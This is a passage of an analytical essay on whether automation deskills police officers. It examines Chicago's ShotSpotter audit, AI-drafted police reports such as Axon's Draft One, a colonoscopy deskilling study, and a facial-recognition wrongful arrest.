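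Woods also thinks that routine stops are less dangerous for officers than their training suggests, so avoiding a stop may make them only a little safer. Minority drivers may benefit more, because the police stop them disproportionately. Police would still make some stops, since a self-driving car can have a broken taillight or an expired registration. Joh's worry about lost contact is therefore weak for traffic stops. It is stronger for crashes, where officers come to help, and Woods expects self-driving cars to make those meetings rarer too.

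## Police tools in use and the response of other scholars

Joh had few observations of officers working with machines when she made her argument in 2019. In *The Unexpected Consequences of Automation in Policing* (2022), she uses observations from a Chicago audit to argue that officers respond to automation in ways that neither vendors nor police chiefs planned.

Joh starts from the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over a human task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. The term comes from research on automation in fields such as aviation. Designers gave autopilots some of the pilots' tasks to make flying safer, but pilots ignored functions they did not understand and took on new tasks to manage the functions they did use.

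Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, describe "automation surprises," in which the flight system does something the crew did not expect or fails to do something they did expect. For example, a crew may believe the plane will level off at a certain altitude and learn otherwise only when it flies past that altitude. Pilots in these studies asked questions like "What is it doing now?" The risk of a surprise is greatest when the system acts without an immediate command, the crew only partly understands it, and it gives little sign of what it will do next.

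This research partly conflicts with Joh's 2019 argument. Woods and Sarter found that new automation consistently required new knowledge, because pilots had to manage a system and deal with its anomalies. They wanted airlines to invest more in human expertise, but saw commercial pressure to cut training. On their account, automation raises the skill an operator needs, while employers assume the opposite. Officers might also become less competent that way, but the cause would be poor training, which a police department can fix.

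### Gunshot detection in Chicago

ShotSpotter is a network of microphones used to detect gunfire. An algorithm picks out likely shots and estimates where they came from. A company employee then listens to the recording, and the police get an alert if she agrees that it was gunfire. In 2018 Chicago signed a three-year, $33 million contract covering twelve police districts.

Joh relies on an audit by the Chicago Office of Inspector General, *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). It covers January 2020 to May 2021, when officers responded to 50,176 alerts. They reported evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9.1 percent. About a sixth of the alerts had no recorded outcome, and excluding those raises the share to 10.9 percent. Officers found nothing to confirm most of the alerts, but this doesn't mean the alerts were false, since someone can fire a gun and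 leave before the police arrive.

The auditors could link 1,056 alerts to at least one report of an investigatory stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in connection with these alerts, which Joh mistakenly describes as 1,056 stops. They patted somebody down after 825 of the alerts and recovered a gun after 152. The auditors also cited, as background, a study of 68 large counties that found "no significant impact" on gun homicides or arrests. Joh's draft of May 2022 mistakenly attributes that finding to Chicago.

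Joh is mainly interested in a smaller finding, that some officers cited the number of past ShotSpotter alerts in an area to justify a stop or what they did during it. The auditors searched the text of all stop reports and found 1,366 more that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match any alert by number. They read 72 of these, one from each of the twelve districts for each of six quarters. In thirteen, the officers named a specific alert in the text, so the mismatch was just a record-keeping problem. In ten others, the officers had not been responding to an alert but cited past alerts in this way.

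If the sample is typical, there would be about 190 such reports. The estimate is rough because the auditors took the same number of reports from busy and quiet districts.

One officer was patrolling an area he described as known for its volume of alerts. He saw a man in a car parked more than a foot from the curb adjust his waistband and bend forward. The man's hands trembled when the officer spoke to him. Citing his experience of weapons arrests, the officer concluded that the man had a gun and patted him down. He found no weapon, but there was an opened bottle of cognac in the car. In another case, officers justified a pat-down by citing "many Shot Spotter alerts", gang activity and a heavy object in the pocket of a man who had just given them the finger. He had no weapon either. Only one of the ten stops led to an arrest, of a man who ran from officers and threw a loaded pistol onto a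 roof.

Joh concludes that automation had given police officers new discretion. No directive told them how many alerts, over what period, made a block dangerous, so officers decided for themselves. She compares this to the old practice of calling a place a "high crime area", which courts accept with little proof, and expects officers to do the same with predictive policing software. They might cite "multiple predictive alerts" on a street to justify a stop there.

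I think this is right about discretion, but it is in tension with her 2019 article, in which Joh expected software to take over forming suspicion. These officers formed their own suspicions, from cues such as waistbands and trembling hands, and used the software to support them. Some of them judged badly, but the audit contains no evidence that they had once judged better or that anyone had lost a skill.

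The claim that ShotSpotter changed officers' behavior is uncertain. Officers were citing high crime areas long before it existed, and the auditors did not compare these reports with earlier ones or with reports from districts without sensors. Officers may have stopped people they would otherwise have left alone, or they may only have described the same kinds of stops differently in their reports. The auditors concluded that perceptions of frequent alerts "may be" changing policing, but Joh's draft omits "may be" when it quotes the rest of that phrase.

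"Automation surprise" also fits the Chicago case only loosely, because the term describes a machine that surprises its user, as in a cockpit. The substitution myth better describes what happened in Chicago, where the officers departed from the plan and the microphones did nothing unexpected.

Discretion had also moved to the company. Joh recounts an Associated Press investigation of the case of Michael Williams, whom Chicago police arrested for murder after a passenger was shot in his car. The algorithm had classified the key sound as a firework with 98 percent confidence, and an employee relabeled it as a gunshot. Williams spent eleven months in jail before a judge dismissed the case for insufficient evidence. The company disputed the AP's account. The case is an odd example for critics of automation, because the prosecution relied on the employee's decision to overrule the software.

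The City of Chicago (2024) announced in February 2024 that it would not renew its ShotSpotter contract, and the system stopped operating that September, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Chicago police no longer using ShotSpotter gunshot detection technology, sensor takedown begins* (2024). WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that homicides fell by about 29 percent in 2025, to a 60-year low, and by about 32 percent in the neighborhoods that had had sensors. These figures make it hard to argue that the city could not manage without the sensors, though they don't show that removing them helped.

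In November 2026, Chicago voters overwhelmingly supported a referendum on resuming gunshot detection, according to CBS News' *Chicago voters back return of gunshot detection technology*. The mayor's staff had planned to test a new system in six districts, and nine firms, including the maker of ShotSpotter, had bid for a contract. The city then changed its plans for the test, according to CBS News' *City making changes to Chicago's gunshot detection pilot program*. On November 18, the city council gave the chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, according to Lum (2026), in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

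### Reports that software drafts

Joh's 2019 forecast about paperwork has more clearly come true. In April 2024 Axon, the body camera company, launched Draft One, which uses a language model to draft incident reports from the camera's audio. The officer fills in blanks, edits the text and submits it as her own. The software can also check that she is reading the draft by inserting a nonsensical detail that she must delete.

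The main selling point is saving time, but the evidence that the tools do so is poor. *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomized trial by Adams and colleagues, tested Draft One in the patrol division of a medium-sized police department. Across 85 officers and 755 reports, the officers who had the software did not finish their reports any faster. A further analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year also found no time saved. Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025) found that a different tool added 18.5 minutes per incident, according to a summary by Adams that the ACLU published.

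These results may not last. Draft One launched on GPT-4 Turbo, which is now far behind the best models, and better drafts need less correction. So far, though, officers spend as long on their reports as before. This is evidence against both Joh's expectation that they would hand the task to a machine and the optimists' hope that they would gain time to talk to residents.

In a newer study of report quality, Adams and his co-authors gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 police supervisors who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The supervisors did no better than chance at identifying the Draft One reports. They also rated each report for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. The Draft One reports used longer words, were harder to read, and were rated no better overall than the others. They were rated less accurate, by an amount that would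 move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

The accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038, which is weak evidence when researchers test five separate ratings, because the chance that at least one looks significant by luck is well above 5 percent. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader, and a report can seem accurate and still be wrong. The supervisors' failure to spot the software's work is more troubling for Joh's question about deskilling, because if an officer slowly lost the ability to write a sound report, the sergeant who approves her reports might not notice.

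### Why it matters who writes the first draft

Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who had predicted how judges would treat crime forecasts, objects to these tools even where they work. He argues that officers take responsibility for a report by writing it. A police report often determines whether a prosecutor brings charges and what plea deal she offers. An officer who writes it herself has to commit to an account of what happened, and a defense lawyer can hold her to it in court. That commitment weakens if a machine writes the first draft. Mary Fan reviewed Ferguson's argument for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship.

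Ferguson also thinks that tedious paperwork does some good, because an officer who knows that an arrest will mean an hour of typing has a reason to let a minor offense go. Software that spares her the typing removes that reason. This part of his argument depends on the software saving time, so the trial results weaken it for now.

He also worries that a language model, which predicts likely text, may fill gaps in the story with details that reports of this kind usually contain. In a weak case, such details could hide that the officer had no probable cause.

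Fan points out that officers were copying and pasting stock phrases long before language models existed, and that many reports read alike. So writing reports without these models did not always take much thought. Still, courts credit an officer's expertise only if she can explain what made her suspicious, and writing reports gives her regular practice. The ability to explain her suspicions seems to me the most vulnerable of the skills that automation might erode.

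The current design limits the damage to officers' skills. Because the draft comes from audio, it can include what people said but not what the officer saw, such as a glance or a bulging pocket. The officer must add those details herself. A tool that also analyzed the video could take over that part of the work.

Two states passed laws on AI-written police reports in 2025, and EFF, the digital rights group, summarizes both. Utah requires a disclaimer on any report that generative AI wrote in whole or in part, and the officer must certify that she has checked it for accuracy. California also requires disclosure and makes departments keep the first draft. Axon had designed Draft One not to store that draft, and one of its product managers said the purpose was to avoid "disclosure headaches" for customers. Without the first draft, an officer whose testimony contradicts her report can blame the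 software, and nobody can check whether she is right. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, went further and refused to accept any narrative written with AI.

The California rule could also help answer Joh's question. A researcher with access to first drafts and final reports could measure how much officers edit the drafts, and whether they edit less after a year with the software. Fewer edits might only mean that the drafts had improved, so the researcher would have to plant errors in some drafts and count how many of those errors officers caught.

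### What a measurement of lost skill looks like

Budzyń and colleagues tested what doctors could do without an AI tool after using it for a while, which neither the Chicago audit nor these studies of report writing did for police officers. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025) covers four centers in Poland that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors there still performed some examinations without it, so the researchers could compare unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after.

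Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterward, they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. These were experienced doctors, and a drop of six percentage points within months is large. If the drop reflects lost skill, deskilling can happen much faster than Joh's examples from factories and taxis suggest.

But the study was observational, and the two groups of patients may have differed. The centers also performed far more colonoscopies in the second period, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Only 19 doctors took part. The result is a good reason to look for the same effect elsewhere, but it does not establish the size of the effect, even in medicine.

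It is also difficult to apply to the police. A doctor examines whoever is on the list and a laboratory confirms what she removes, whereas an officer chooses whom to stop. The obvious police equivalent is the share of pat-downs that turn up a weapon, but that share can rise because officers stop fewer people and keep to the clearest cases, and nobody learns about the armed people they fail to notice.

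A rough version is still possible in Chicago. Officers there had to file stop reports while the sensors were running. If they have kept doing so, a researcher could compare the twelve districts before and after September 2024, using the rest of the city as a control. The comparison could show whether officers began citing "high crime area" instead of "ShotSpotter alerts", and whether their pat-downs found weapons more or less often. If the city brings gunshot detection back in only some districts, the researcher could make a second comparison.

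### How other scholars have responded

Joh's 2019 article does not seem to have started much of a debate about deskilling. Scholars who cite her often do so on other subjects. Jordan Woods and Vagle, for example, cite her on traffic enforcement and reckless automation.

Vagle's argument is close to Joh's, though. He opens with Angela Lipps, whom police arrested in July 2025 while she was babysitting at her home in Tennessee. Facial recognition software had linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time, and an ordinary investigation would have found it. She was in jail until a judge dismissed the charges on December 24.

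Vagle classifies the Lipps case as "cognitive surrender", in which people accept a machine's answer in place of their own reasoning. This differs from deskilling and calls for a different remedy. The investigators presumably still knew how to check an alibi but did not do so. A rule requiring independent evidence before an arrest could correct that quickly, and West Fargo's police chief said his department had changed its AI policies. Officers who had forgotten how to investigate would need retraining. Cognitive surrender can also lead to deskilling, since a detective who never checks the software's answers gets no practice at checking.

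Ferguson has a similar worry about AI-drafted reports, but his concern is accountability, and his objection would stand even if every officer remained an excellent writer. His case is easier to defend than Joh's because he does not need to show that anyone's ability has declined. For the same reason, his work cannot be used as evidence for deskilling.

The optimists mostly don't address Joh's claim, which is about what officers can do by themselves. Capers's hopes for technology and the police chiefs' description of ShotSpotter as a "game-changer" concern how well a department performs with its machines. Both sides could be right. Whether the loss of skill matters then depends on how often officers must work without the tool or catch its mistakes. In the Lipps case, officers failed to catch a mistake, and Lipps spent more than five months in jail as a result.
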